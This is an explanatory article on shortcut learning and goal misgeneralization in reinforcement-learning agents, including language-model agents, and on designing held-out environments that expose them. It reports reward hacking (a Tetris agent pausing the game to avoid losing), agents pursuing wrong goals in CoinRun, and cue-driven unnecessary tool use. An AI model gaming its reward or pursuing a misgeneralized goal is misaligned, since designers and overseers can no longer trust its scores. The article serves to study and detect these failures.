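# Testing reinforcement-learning agents in unfamiliar environments to detect shortcut learning

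## How agents are trained by reward and why tests on familiar tasks can mislead

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by reward. The agent acts, receives a number that measures how well it did, and changes so that well-rewarded behaviour becomes more likely. The method has produced strong players of Go and StarCraft, and it is now a common stage in training language models to write code, search the web or operate other software.

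An agent that scores well after training by reward may have learned to do the task, or it may have learned a shortcut, roughly a rule that earns reward only because of a coincidence in its training environment. Researchers try to tell these apart by testing the agent in a different environment, where the coincidence no longer holds. Understanding why this is necessary, and harder than it sounds, requires knowing how the training works and what the usual tests measure.

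### Learning from reward

ALFWorld is a text-only simulated household that researchers often use to train agents. The household is the agent's environment. Suppose the agent is told to put an apple on the table. It receives a short description of what is in view, called an observation, and types a command, called an action, such as "open fridge" or "take apple". The simulator carries out the command and returns a new observation. Each observation covers only part of the environment, so an apple in a closed fridge does not appear in the text until the agent opens the door. The episode ends when the apple is on the table or the agent has used up its turns. The agent then receives a reward, here 1 for success and 0 for failure.

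The policy is the agent's rule for choosing its next action from what it has observed so far. It normally assigns probabilities to actions, so the same agent can behave differently on two attempts at the same task. Training depends on this variation and has little other information to use. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (Liu, Guan and colleagues, 2026) points out that many practical environments report only success or failure at the end of an episode, so an agent that issues thirty commands gets one number, with no indication of which commands helped.

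### From language model to agent

Reinforcement learning for language models at first mostly treated a single question and answer as the whole task. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) describes the later move to agents that act over many steps with a partial view of their surroundings. A language model by itself only produces text, and software called a harness turns it into an agent. The harness gives the model its instructions and the record of the episode so far, reads a command from the model's reply, runs it, adds the result to the record and starts the next turn. Many commands call tools, such as a search engine, a database or a command line.

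A reported score measures a model and its harness together, and the choice of harness can change it greatly. Lee, Rahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Learning What vs. Learning How*, ran one small model through several harnesses on MedAgentBench, a set of tasks involving patient records. With no training between runs, its mean success ranged from about 4% to 36%. The model also solved some tasks under weaker harnesses that it failed under the strongest. Lee and colleagues therefore distinguish knowing how to solve a task from interface competence, the ability to act through a given harness. For example, a coding agent can find the right fix and still mishandle the command line.

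### Scoring attempts against each other

Training has the agent attempt many tasks and adjusts the model's parameters to make the actions in good attempts more probable. The standard for a good attempt should depend on how often the agent solves the task, because a success provides a lot of new information if the agent nearly always fails, but none if it always succeeds.

Group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, sets the standard by comparison. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced it for mathematical problems, and researchers now use it widely for agents. The agent makes $G$ attempts at the same task, attempt $i$ earns reward $r_i$, and its score, known as the advantage, is the reward minus the group's average:

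$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} r_j$$

If an agent attempts a task six times, the group size that Lee and colleagues use, and succeeds twice, the average reward is 1/3. Each success therefore has an advantage of +2/3 and each failure −1/3. The update raises the probability of everything the agent wrote in the two successes, both reasoning and commands, and lowers the probability of what it wrote in the four failures. If all six attempts succeed or all six fail, every advantage is zero and the task contributes nothing to the update in that round.

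GRPO simplifies an older method that needs a second model, about the same size as the agent, to estimate the expected reward. GRPO uses the group average instead, which saves a lot of computation. The original GRPO also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) objected that this division gives extra weight to questions that are far too easy or far too hard. Lee and colleagues leave it out, which gives the formula above. Many versions also limit how much one update can change the policy.

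With or without these refinements, the formula uses only the rewards, not how the agent earned them, so two attempts at the same task with equal rewards get equal advantages. If the apple is in the fridge in every training household, an agent that goes to the fridge out of habit earns 1, just like an agent that searches the kitchen properly. The habit may even earn more reward on average, because a careful search sometimes runs out of turns. Every word of an attempt also shares the attempt's score, so a pointless mannerism that happens to appear in successful attempts gets credit.

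Developers sometimes deliberately reward only the result, not how the model reaches it. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's account of its reasoning models, describes a version trained with a reward "solely based on the correctness of final predictions", apart from a second reward for using the required format. The developers suspected that reasoning patterns prescribed by people would hold the model back. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, so letting it find its own methods evidently helped. This freedom lets a model find methods that nobody wrote down, both good and bad.

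*Prioritizing the Best* (2026) studied models that answer questions about images. Training that rewarded only correct answers raised accuracy but left unchanged the share of answers that were both correct and supported by the model's stated reasoning, because correct answers with reasoning that failed to support them became much more common. The share that was both correct and supported averaged 47.4% over five benchmarks, compared with 54.7% when the reward also compared the correct attempts with one another. This shows that rewarding answers can raise accuracy without making sound reasoning more common. It does not establish that the models learned a shortcut, since the written reasoning may be a poor record of how a model reached its answer. The models also weren't agents acting over many turns.

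### Clever Hans

The best-known case of this problem is Hans, a horse that Wilhelm von Osten, a mathematics teacher, exhibited in the early 1900s. Hans appeared to add, read, spell and keep track of the calendar. He answered by tapping a hoof, and correct answers earned him bread, carrots and sometimes sugar. Von Osten was sincere, and a commission of thirteen people, including a circus manager and a zoo director, looked for trickery in 1904 and found none.

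In experiments described in his 1907 report, *Clever Hans*, the psychologist Oskar Pfungst varied whether the questioner knew the answer. In the trials where nobody present knew it, an experimenter held up a number card that only the horse could see, or two men each whispered a number into the horse's ear and asked for the sum. Pfungst also fitted the horse with large blinders and compared trials in which it could see the questioner with trials in which it could not.

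| Test | Cue available | Cue removed |
|---|---|---|
| Reading number cards | 98% right (42 trials) | 8% right (49 trials) |
| Adding two numbers | 29 of 31 right | 3 of 31 right |
| Blinders, questioner in view or hidden | 89% right (56 trials) | 6% right (35 trials) |

Hans was watching the questioner's head. After asking a question, people leaned forward slightly to watch the hoof, and the horse began to tap. When the count reached the right number, they unknowingly jerked their heads up very slightly, and the horse stopped. Pfungst confirmed this by giving the signals deliberately. He asked for the sum of 3 and 4 but stayed bent forward until the horse had tapped 14 times, and it stopped there. Twenty-six trials of this kind gave similar results.

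Pfungst also took care to rule out other explanations. A horse may fail because it is tired or because the conditions are strange, and neither would show that it cannot add. Researchers call such an alternative cause a confound. Pfungst mixed the two kinds of trial together so that fatigue would affect both. The horse wore the blinders whether or not the questioner was in view, so discomfort from the blinders could not explain the difference.

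An earlier series of trials with smaller blinders nearly led to the wrong conclusion. In 39 of the 108 trials, nobody could tell whether Hans had seen his questioner, and he answered 72% of those correctly. Von Osten counted them as trials in which Hans could not see, which made it appear that the horse was right about half the time without seeing his questioner.

Researchers now build the same situation into language-model training on purpose. For example, *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) adds a tag to training questions. The tag imitates a web-index marker but is unrelated to whether the agent needs to search.

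### Why new tasks are not enough

Hans could usually answer a new sum made up on the spot by von Osten, or by one of the few other questioners he responded to dependably, as long as the questioner knew the answer and stood in view. Asking new questions did not reveal that he was relying on a cue, because the cue came with every question.

Developers usually test a machine-learning system by dividing a pool of examples or tasks at random, training on one part and testing on the other. This catches memorization, since an agent that has only stored its answers will fail on tasks it has not met, but it does not catch reliance on a feature that both parts share. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) demonstrates this with a network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In training, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom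 left, and moons in the other two corners. The network did well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but it fell to random guessing when the shapes could appear anywhere, because it had learned to classify them by location.

A larger test of the same kind would not have helped. If two rules give the same answers on everything the training pool can produce, they have the same expected score on that pool, and adding test items only makes the estimate of that score more precise.

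An agent's training and test tasks usually come from the same environment. Lee and colleagues keep the two sets of tasks strictly apart, but in one of their benchmarks, Reasoning Gym, the same 96 programs generate the puzzles for both. Training used random seeds 0 and 1, and testing used seed 2. This split can show whether a model has learned those families of puzzle, but any quirk in a generator appears in both the training and test puzzles. (They also hold back one harness per benchmark, which tests something different.) In the imagined household, the test might change the rooms and furniture but leave the apple in the fridge. *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (Xi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that most evaluations of agents trained this way stay within one environment, and that the test tasks often closely overlap with the training tasks.

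The alternative is to hold back whole environments. Here, a regime is a set of environments with the same rules, interface and statistical regularities, such as one hospital or one period in a market. A held-out regime is one that the developers use neither for training nor for model selection, which is the choice of which version of the agent to report. Developers can easily use it for model selection by accident. A team that saves ten versions during training and publishes whichever did best in the "unseen" environment has used that environment to build its agent. Liu and colleagues avoid this by averaging over the last four saved versions.

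Even a properly held-out score means little without the base model's score for comparison. The base model is the model just before the reinforcement learning under study, including any earlier training. Xi and colleagues trained a model with 3 billion parameters in ALFWorld and then tested it on BabyAI, a grid world in which it had not trained. Its score was 64.7 out of 100, compared with 61.8 for the base model, so most of that score did not come from skills learned in ALFWorld.

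Language models are also difficult to test because they learn from so much text. If that text included the test tasks, or facts that give away their answers, the test is contaminated. The model may then score highly through recall, even though the test regime was not part of its reinforcement learning.

In ALFWorld itself, the same training raised the model's score from 13.2 to 91.8, while the average gain across the four other environments was 4.9 points. The agent may have learned little beyond the quirks of a simulated house. Or it may have learned to search a house but had little use for that skill in the other environments, which included a web shop and an item-crafting game with different commands and different things to know. Xi and colleagues link the weak transfer to differences in background knowledge and interface. We would expect much the same drop under either explanation, so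 choosing between them requires understanding what an agent's performance elsewhere reveals about what it learned in training.

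## What counts as a shortcut

Much of the later research on shortcuts starts from the account that Geirhos and colleagues gave in 2020. They sort the rules that a learning system could end up following into nested sets:

$$\text{all rules} \supset \text{rules that fit the training data} \supset \text{rules that pass an ordinary test} \supset \text{the intended solution}$$

An ordinary test here means new examples from the same source as the training examples. In the stars-and-moons exercise, a network that answered "star" whenever it found a white pixel would not fit the training data, since both shapes contain white pixels. A network that had only memorized the training pictures would fit them but fail on new ones, which is overfitting. At least three rules pass the ordinary test: going by shape, going by location, and counting white pixels, which works because the moons are smaller than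 the stars. Most people would say shape is the right basis. The other two rules are shortcuts because they pass the ordinary test but fail when conditions change.

Different shortcuts fail under different changes. Moving the shapes exposes a network that classifies them by location, but a network that counts pixels would pass that test, and only varying the sizes would expose it. Passing a test with one such change therefore rules out only the shortcuts which that change disrupts.

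Geirhos and colleagues worked mostly with image classifiers, but they see the same pattern in robots that learn in a simulator and do worse in the real world because they adapted to details of the simulation. So for an agent, a shortcut is a decision rule that earns reward in training by relying on a regularity the task does not depend on, and that fails when the regularity no longer holds. The rule often responds to a cue, a feature that accompanied reward or the right action in training without being a reason for either.

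It is surprisingly hard to turn this into mathematics. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) divides the input into a core part and a spurious part, and calls a feature spurious if it helps to predict the target $y$ in training, even for someone who already knows the core part, but no longer helps in deployment:

$$z_{\text{spurious}} \not\perp y \mid z_{\text{core}} \ \text{ in training}, \qquad z_{\text{spurious}} \perp y \mid z_{\text{core}} \ \text{ in deployment}$$

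This definition covers many cases but leaves out the stars and moons. In that exercise, shape fully determines the answer, so location adds no information once the shape is known, even in training, yet the network still used location. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) notes that the field still has no unified formal definition, and gaps like this are one reason to expect that agreeing on one will take a while.

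### The CoinRun experiment

The best-known shortcut in a game-playing agent comes from CoinRun, a simple platform game. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent that started at the left of each level and had to avoid enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin earned 10 points, and nothing else earned any. The agent trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 generated levels, all of which had the coin at the far right, next to a wall. The researchers then tested it on levels with the coin in a random reachable place.

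The agent generally ignored the coin and went on to the end of the level. It still handled the obstacles well. The 100,000 training levels had given it plenty of practice at jumping and dodging, but the coin had been at the end of every one.

The score alone would not have shown this clearly, because an agent that runs through a level often touches the coin by accident. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, repeated the experiment and tested their agent on 50,000 levels. It got the coin in 59.13% of them, but a crude program that only moved or jumped to the right got it in 55.50%. The small difference may come from the trained agent's skill at avoiding hazards. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, hid the coin from their own CoinRun agent, and its reward stayed nearly the same.

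"Go right" and "go to the wall" would both explain this behaviour, so Langosco and colleagues built levels in which the agent could pass through the wall. It kept going right all 114 times it reached the wall. Training also used a second network, the critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come. Its estimate was highest at the wall, and the coin's presence did not discernibly change it. The two networks had learned different shortcuts even though they trained together on the same rewards.

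When just 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins, the agent missed far fewer coins in the test. A small loss of reward was apparently enough to change its behavior. If an agent that always goes right picks up about 55% of misplaced coins by accident, as in the rerun by Armstrong and colleagues, it would miss only about 0.9% of the reward available in training.

An agent may still learn a shortcut even if some training levels reward the intended solution more. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple argument for this. Suppose that the reward in each level lies between 0 and 1, and that the shortcut earns less than the intended solution in a share $\alpha$ of the training levels. An agent that always follows the shortcut then loses at most $\alpha$ on average. Training only finds a policy within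 some margin $\varepsilon$ of the best one, so if $\alpha \le \varepsilon$, the shortcut is good enough for training to stop there. In two of the paper's three maze tasks, ordinary training produced the shortcut until about 10% of the levels rewarded the intended solution more. In the third, about 1% was enough to prevent it.

What varies in training matters, as well as how often it varies. Shah and colleagues varied the coin's position only within the rightmost 20% of each training level, but their agent still learned to find coins anywhere. In a maze with cheese in the top right corner, Langosco and colleagues found that the agent kept using location until the cheese could appear across quite a large region. Nobody has a general figure for how much variation is enough.

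### Who decides what was intended

Nothing in the star and moon pictures favours shape over location. Geirhos and colleagues accept this. They write that the intended solution is "clearly in the eye of the beholder", although people often have clear expectations about it.

Researchers also differ on what makes a cue bad. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024) examined 287 papers and found four criteria for calling a correlation spurious: it would not generalize to new data (44% of papers), it was not relevant to the problem (36%), using it was harmful (28%), or a person would not use it (18%). Some papers used more than one. These criteria can conflict. A pattern too faint for people to see might work on every image a system will ever process, and it would then be spurious by the last criterion but not by the first.

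In another maze experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then placed it in mazes with a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. The agent went for the gem 89% of the time. Whether this is a mistake depends on whether the designers wanted it to seek lines or yellow objects. The training reward didn't distinguish between these goals, because every line in training was yellow.

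In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to reach objects with a particular shape and colour, then offered them pairs of objects in 276 test environments. Shape usually influenced the agents' choices more than colour did, the opposite of the result with the yellow gem. Most of the agents had trained on one object and then on another, and they still preferred features of the first object after the second stage, even when those features were no longer rewarded. A shortcut that seems to come from the latest round of training may therefore be older, which is another reason to test the base model as well.

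Somebody has to state the intended solution, preferably before the test, because afterwards it is easy to call any disappointing behaviour a shortcut. Shah and colleagues distinguish three objectives. The ideal objective is what the designers have in mind, the design objective is what they write down as the reward, and the revealed objective is the one that best describes what the agent does. The ideal objective determines the intended solution, and the reward is only evidence of what the designers intended.

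### Memorization, reward hacking and wrong goals

An agent that has memorized its training tasks repeats the actions that worked in them. Langosco and colleagues give the example of a policy that has memorized one route through a grid from a fixed start to a fixed goal. If the start changes, the policy moves at random, so an ordinary test detects the memorization, though it would miss a shortcut.

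In reward hacking, the agent exploits a fault in the reward. Geirhos and colleagues mention a program learning Tetris that found it could avoid losing by pausing the game. If the reward only penalizes losing, pausing is an excellent policy, and it will work just as well in a new version of Tetris with the same reward, so testing in a held-out regime may never expose it. In CoinRun, by contrast, the reward was correct, and an agent that ran past the coin got nothing. One useful check is to score the agent's behaviour in the new regime with the training reward. If the score is high but the designers are still unhappy with the behaviour, the fault is in the reward.

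This check isn't always possible. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model that learned from people's ratings of its answers, gave detailed advice on how to steal from a grocery store when asked. Shah and colleagues suggest that it may have learned to be informative from harmless questions and carried this over to a harmful one. But the raters had instructions to put helpfulness above harmlessness, so they might have rewarded that answer, a question Shah and colleagues leave open.

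In goal misgeneralization, as in CoinRun, an agent keeps its abilities in a new environment but pursues the wrong goal. Shah and colleagues also require that the agent be capable of the intended task there. One of their agents had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following a bot that knew the order. When they replaced the bot with one that always went to a wrong sphere next, the agent kept following it, even though it could observe the negative rewards, and did far worse than an agent moving at random. When they instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck. Both are failures to generalize, but only following the bot counts as goal misgeneralization.

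Goal misgeneralization and shortcut learning overlap a lot. Abdel Sadek and colleagues say they differ in emphasis: goal misgeneralization concerns a shortcut in what the agent seems to want, and shortcut learning concerns one in how it acts. "Go right" is an example of both. A shortcut can also leave an agent with no sensible goal, as Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023) show in *Bad Habits*. Their agent sees a green or purple signal at the start of a maze and must reach the goal of the same colour at the other end. It learns to take one path after a green signal and another after a purple one. Once on a path, it no longer needs to remember the signal, because it can choose the goal based on which path it is on. When the researchers added a patch of ice that pushed the agent from one path to the other, it could no longer choose the correct goal.

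The agent created that cue itself by always taking the same two paths, and as long as it stayed on them, ignoring the signal was optimal. *Breaking Habits* (2025) distinguishes such cases from failures in a different environment, because here the agent can fail in its training environment just by leaving its usual route. An agent can therefore have learned a shortcut even when its training score is the best possible.

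### Shortcuts and local knowledge

Some behaviors that fail in other environments are legitimate specialization rather than shortcuts, because the agent is using facts about the place where it is supposed to work. For example, the household agent that always looks for apples in the fridge is acting sensibly if it will only ever work for a family that keeps them there.

The formal definition in *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* is useful despite its gap, because it makes what counts as a shortcut depend on where the system will operate. Under this definition, a feature is not spurious if it remains informative in deployment. The same rule can therefore be local knowledge in an agent built for one house and a shortcut in an agent built for any house. We can't tell which it is from a low score in a second house, since the rule would stop working there in either case.

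It is more informative to look at what the agent does when the regularity no longer holds. An agent that finds the fridge empty and goes on to search the cupboards was treating the fridge as a good first guess, while one that keeps opening and closing the fridge door has learned a rule about fridges instead of the task.

Trading offers a harder case. Suppose an agent trains on several years of a steadily rising market and learns to buy after every fall in price. It makes money, but so would an agent that bought on random days, because nearly everything went up later. If prices gain no more after a dip than after any other day, the dip is only a cue and the profit comes from the rising market. This is a shortcut if the designers wanted an agent that can tell a temporary fall from a lasting one. A long decline would reveal it, but the agent would lose money. Comparing the agent with random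 buying in the training years would avoid those losses, and is much the same check as comparing the CoinRun agent with a program that only goes right.

But perhaps dips in that market really did recover unusually well, for example because a large fund always bought then. The agent would then have learned something true about the market. We could fairly call it a specialist if its job was to trade there while the fund was active, but not if its job was to trade in general. I doubt any amount of data from those years would settle which job it had, so the designers have to specify it.

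A similar problem arises when a doctor relies on one laboratory. Suppose the laboratory's potassium readings run slightly high because blood samples wait a long time before analysis, and the doctor learns to discount small elevations. This is good practice at that hospital, but at a hospital with a faster laboratory the doctor would overlook patients whose potassium really is high. At the first hospital, a doctor who knows why the readings run high makes the same decisions as one who has only learned to ignore small elevations. If they both move to the second hospital, the doctor who knows the cause will ask how the new laboratory handles its samples, while the other has no reason to ask.

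Now suppose the laboratory runs a certain test at night only when the ward staff are already worried, and the doctor treats any night-time result as a sign of serious illness, regardless of its value. The time of the test helps predict illness, but only because it reflects the staff's judgement, much as Hans's answers reflected his questioner's. If the doctor's job is to notice what the staff have missed, this habit is useless even at this hospital, where it predicts illness correctly.

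Image classifiers have done something similar. Geirhos and colleagues describe a pneumonia detector that could recognize which hospital an X-ray came from, for instance by a metal token on the scan. It combined this with each hospital's pneumonia rate to make reasonably good predictions. A hospital's pneumonia rate is legitimate evidence that a human doctor would also use. But the designers wanted a system that could find pneumonia in the image, and this one performed surprisingly poorly on scans from new hospitals.

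### Unnecessary searches by a language-model agent

So far the shortcuts have cost the agent reward once the regularity broke. *Spurious Tool Use* studies agents that pick a tool for the wrong reason, and its definition does not require any such loss. Let $x_c$ be the part of a question that matters, $a$ an irrelevant feature such as a tag, and $T_s$ a tool. A policy $\pi$ has a spurious correlation if

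$$\pi(T_s \mid x_c, a) \gg \pi(T_s \mid x_c) \quad \text{and} \quad P(R{=}1 \mid x_c, T_s) \le P(R{=}1 \mid x_c, T \neq T_s)$$

The tag makes the agent much more likely to use the tool, but using the tool does not make its answer more likely to be correct.

The researchers used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter language model, on 500 factual questions and 500 mathematics questions. The model could search the web, which helps with the factual questions, or run Python code, which helps with the mathematics. In each training run, the researchers added one cue to all the factual questions and none of the mathematics questions. They then gave the model new mathematics questions, each with and without the cue, and compared how often it searched. Some of these questions came from DeepMath, the source of the mathematics training questions, and others came from GSM8K, a set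 of school-level problems not used in training.

| Cue in training | Search rate on DeepMath, with and without cue | Search rate on GSM8K, with and without cue |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation web-index marker | 22.6% and 2.7% | 40.1% and 0.9% |
| Instruction on how to format the answer | 23.4% and 1.7% | 9.5% and 0.0% |
| "Reference" tag | 9.5% and 1.8% | 21.3% and 1.2% |

The web-index marker raised the rate of unnecessary searches by 19.9 points on DeepMath and 39.2 points on GSM8K. The base model hardly ever searched on these questions, with or without a cue. An agent trained on the same questions without cues searched at most 1.8 points more often when a cue appeared. The extra searching therefore came from reinforcement learning with the cue, although each figure comes from a single training run.

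A shortcut need not reduce reward. With the marker present, accuracy was 83.0% on GSM8K, compared with 84.4% without it, and on DeepMath the difference was 0.6 points. The agent could search, ignore what it found and still answer correctly. "Fails" in the definition therefore has to cover doing the wrong thing as well as getting a lower score. A shortcut can also reduce reward, as with the formatting instruction, where accuracy on GSM8K dropped from 93.4% to 81.6%.

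Cues that suggested programming, such as the header of a Python notebook, had little effect when the researchers attached them to the mathematics questions. They raised unnecessary Python use on factual questions by at most 5.2 points, and the cue with the largest effect raised it nearly as much in an agent trained without that cue. The researchers point out that during training the model improved from about 45% to 75% on factual questions but barely improved on mathematics. Perhaps an agent associates a cue with a tool only once it has learned to use the tool well.

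The programming cues may also have been weaker, so the researchers tested this by swapping the cues. Programming cues on the factual questions raised unnecessary searches by at most 3.5 points, even though the agent had learned to search. Search cues on the mathematics questions raised unnecessary Python use by at most 2.2 points. The large effects needed both a tool that the agent had learned to use and a cue whose meaning matched that tool. This is suggestive, but the evidence about skill comes from only one task that the model learned and one that it did not. It would be more convincing to train the same model until it did well at the mathematics and then repeat the test.

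The researchers also varied how reliably the formatting-instruction cue went with questions that needed a search. When the match was perfect, the cue raised searches on DeepMath by 21.7 points. At 90% and 80% the rise was about 12 points, and at 70% it was zero. The threshold for this cue is therefore between 70% and 80%, but it could well be different for another. Exceptions in 20% of cases did not remove this habit, even though exceptions in only 2% made a large difference in CoinRun. One likely reason is that running past a coin loses the reward for that level, whereas an unnecessary search often loses no reward, so the exceptions do little to discourage searching.

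If that is right, the remedy is to penalize unnecessary searches. The researchers used another language model, GPT-5 Nano, to judge each tool call, and subtracted 0.5 from the reward for each one judged unnecessary. Searches on mathematics questions dropped to almost zero, with or without the cue, and accuracy did not fall. An agent that had stopped searching altogether would also pass this test, so the same comparison on factual questions would be useful. The penalty still depends on the designer's intended solution, because the judge's prompt rules out using a tool for trivial arithmetic or double-checking, which a different designer might want to encourage.

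The GSM8K results matter most for testing in unfamiliar environments. The agent had never trained on those problems, but the web-index marker had about twice as large an effect there as on DeepMath. The shortcut carried over because the researchers added the same marker to the new questions. If they had tested only the plain GSM8K questions, they would have seen searches on 0.9% of them and might have concluded that nothing was wrong. They would probably also have missed the shortcut if they had put the marker on every question and measured only accuracy.

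## Choosing what to change and what to keep in an unfamiliar environment

An unfamiliar environment reveals a shortcut only if it breaks the regularity that the shortcut depends on. But if the environment differs too much from the training environment, even an agent that learned the task properly may fail. Test designers therefore have to decide which features of the training environment to change and which to keep, and a precise way to describe how environments differ makes this easier.

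### Regimes as sets of contexts

The standard mathematical model of an agent's environment is the Markov decision process. It consists of the possible states, the available actions, the reward, and the probability of moving from one state to another after each action. A contextual Markov decision process describes a whole family of environments by adding a context, a setting that stays fixed during an episode but can change between episodes. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, write it as

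$$\mathcal{M} = \big(S',\, A,\, O,\, R,\, T,\, C,\, \phi,\, p(s' \mid c),\, p(c)\big)$$

Here $S'$ is the set of states, leaving out the context, and $A$, $O$ and $C$ are the sets of actions, observations and contexts. $R$ is the reward, and $T$ gives the probabilities of moving between states. The function $\phi$ determines what the agent observes, $p(s' \mid c)$ is the distribution of starting states in a given context, and $p(c)$ is the distribution of contexts. A context can be the random seed that generates a game level, or it can be a list of settings such as friction and gravity. In medicine it could be the patient, since patients respond differently to the same treatment.

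The smaller family $\mathcal{M}|_{C'}$ contains only the contexts in $C' \subset C$, with their probabilities rescaled to add up to 1. A regime is a family of this kind whose contexts share the same rules, interface and statistical regularities. The agent trains on $\mathcal{M}|_{C_{\text{train}}}$, and its test score is the average reward it earns on $\mathcal{M}|_{C_{\text{test}}}$ with no further training. In CoinRun, for example, the context determines the level's layout and the coin's position.

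To be usefully held out, a test regime needs more than contexts that were absent from training. *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation* (2024) requires that the training and test contexts not overlap, but it draws both from the same distribution. If nearly every level in that distribution has its coin on the right, so will nearly every test level. Exposing the shortcut requires choosing test contexts by their content, from a part of $C$ where the coin can be elsewhere.

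The formalism also assumes that the actions are the same in every context, so it doesn't directly cover a test that changes the controls. This is less of a problem for language-model agents. Liu and colleagues define an action as a string of text, so the context can determine which strings the environment accepts as commands.

### Training on the test questions

Chen, Zhang and colleagues measured how little a model may gain from seeing the test questions in advance. In *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025), they used GRPO to train one copy of a language model on a benchmark's official training questions and another copy, the "oracle", directly on its test questions. They then scored both copies on the test questions and calculated the gap between them as a share of the oracle's score:

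$$\text{oracle gap} = \frac{P_{\text{oracle}} - P_{\text{train}}}{P_{\text{oracle}}}$$

The table gives the accuracy of a model with 7 billion parameters.

| Benchmark | Before training | Trained on training questions | Trained on test questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 68.80% | 74.04% | 74.00% |
| GSM8K | 88.40% | 91.72% | 91.87% |
| DeepScaler | 35.70% | 42.36% | 42.64% |
| HeadQA | 52.24% | 75.20% | 75.60% |

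Training on the test questions themselves raised accuracy by at most 0.4 points more than ordinary training did. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that the benchmarks no longer measure generalization well. It could also be a sign of excellent generalization, and both readings may be partly right. Whatever the model learned from the training questions, whether real skill or a quirk of the benchmark, worked just as well on the test questions, so we cannot tell from the test score which it was.

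HeadQA, a set of healthcare exam questions, is the most informative case because the model improved by 23 points. Training on a tenth of the questions produced 90% of that improvement. Before training, the 7-billion-parameter model scored slightly lower than a 3-billion-parameter model from the same family, which got 54.96%. Part of the improvement may have come from learning to answer in the expected format, though these figures alone are not enough to tell.

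The researchers also sorted MATH problems into five levels of difficulty and trained a separate model on each level. The five models had nearly the same average score across all levels, but those trained on easy problems did poorly on hard ones. A random split hides this weakness because it puts a similar mixture of easy and hard problems in the training and test sets. All these models answered single questions, so it would be useful to repeat the oracle comparison with agents that act over many turns.

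### From new levels to new domains

The table lists six kinds of change, roughly from small to large, for a household agent that may have learned to look for apples only in the fridge.

| Change | Example | Shortcut it can expose | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| New instances | New rooms, apple still in the fridge | Memorized routes | Whether the agent relies on a cue that the old and new rooms share |
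| New appearance | Same rooms, described in other words | Reliance on particular words | Whether an agent that fails can reason but cannot recognize the objects |
| One broken cue | Apple in a cupboard | Going to the fridge out of habit | Whether the agent has other shortcuts |
| New dynamics | Fridge door swings shut after one turn | Fixed sequences of commands | Whether the old behaviour was sensible under the old rules |
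| New interface | Same house, different commands | Memorized commands | Whether an agent that fails knows what to do but not how to type it |
| New domain | A web shop | Habits that only work in households | Whether an agent that fails lacks knowledge, skill or familiarity with the commands |

The order is only rough, because a change that looks trivial to a person can greatly affect an agent. Researchers also know much more about some of these changes than others. Of the 55 families of environments that Kirk and colleagues catalogued, 42 vary the starting state and 29 vary what the agent observes. Only 19 vary the dynamics, and one of those varies the dynamics alone. Rearranging or repainting a simulated room is usually easier than building a simulator with adjustable physics.

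It also matters whether the test uses new values or new combinations of familiar ones. Suppose that in some training episodes friction varies between 0.5 and 1 while gravity stays at 1, and in others gravity varies over the same range while friction stays at 1. Setting both to 0.5 is a new combination of familiar values, whereas a friction of 0.2 is a new value. Kirk and colleagues warn that an agent trained with standard methods is unlikely to cope with values it has never encountered.

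New combinations of familiar elements are especially useful for exposing shortcuts, since they can break a regularity without showing the agent anything unfamiliar. For example, a CoinRun agent tested with a coin in the middle of a level had seen coins and the middles of levels many times, but never together.

Changes in dynamics need particular care. *Dynamics-Aligned Latent Imagination in Contextual World Models for Zero-Shot Generalization* (2025) describes a typical set-up, in which gravity or friction differs between contexts while the reward stays the same. A simulated robot that sees only the current positions and speeds of its joints cannot tell how strong gravity is. The best movement under weak gravity may be wrong under strong gravity, so no policy that uses only this information can be best in both. A robot that fails such a test may therefore have lacked the information it needed.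 A robot with a memory can infer gravity from the results of its earlier movements, and the agent in the 2025 paper receives its past observations and actions.

### How to design the test

Choosing an environment starts with naming the suspected shortcut specifically enough to identify the cue, the habit and the change that would expose it. One example is "The agent opens the fridge first because that's where the apples were, and will not look elsewhere." A description like "The agent may be overfitting" is too vague. Making the change that exposes the shortcut requires some control over the environment. Changing the random seed often alters dozens of features at once, so Kirk and colleagues recommend environments that combine random generation with settings the researcher can adjust.

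The test should then break the suspected regularity while changing as little else as possible. The cleanest way to do this is to compare the same task with and without a cue. Rewriting a code repository without changing what its programs do applies a similar idea to coding agents. In the household, moving the apple to a cupboard is better than moving the agent to a new house with different rooms, commands and furniture.

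The intended solution must still work in the new environment. Irpan and Song (2019), in *The Principle of Unchanged Optimality in Reinforcement Learning Generalization*, propose a strict version of this rule, in which a single policy should be optimal in every training and test task. They add that the agent should receive all the information it needs to choose the best action. A test for shortcuts can be less strict, since a sensible search for the apple need not be the fastest, but the search must fit within the turn limit. If checking every cupboard takes 35 turns and the episode ends after 30, even a careful agent will often fail. Running a simple search program, or asking a person to try the task, would catch this problem before anyone tests the agent.

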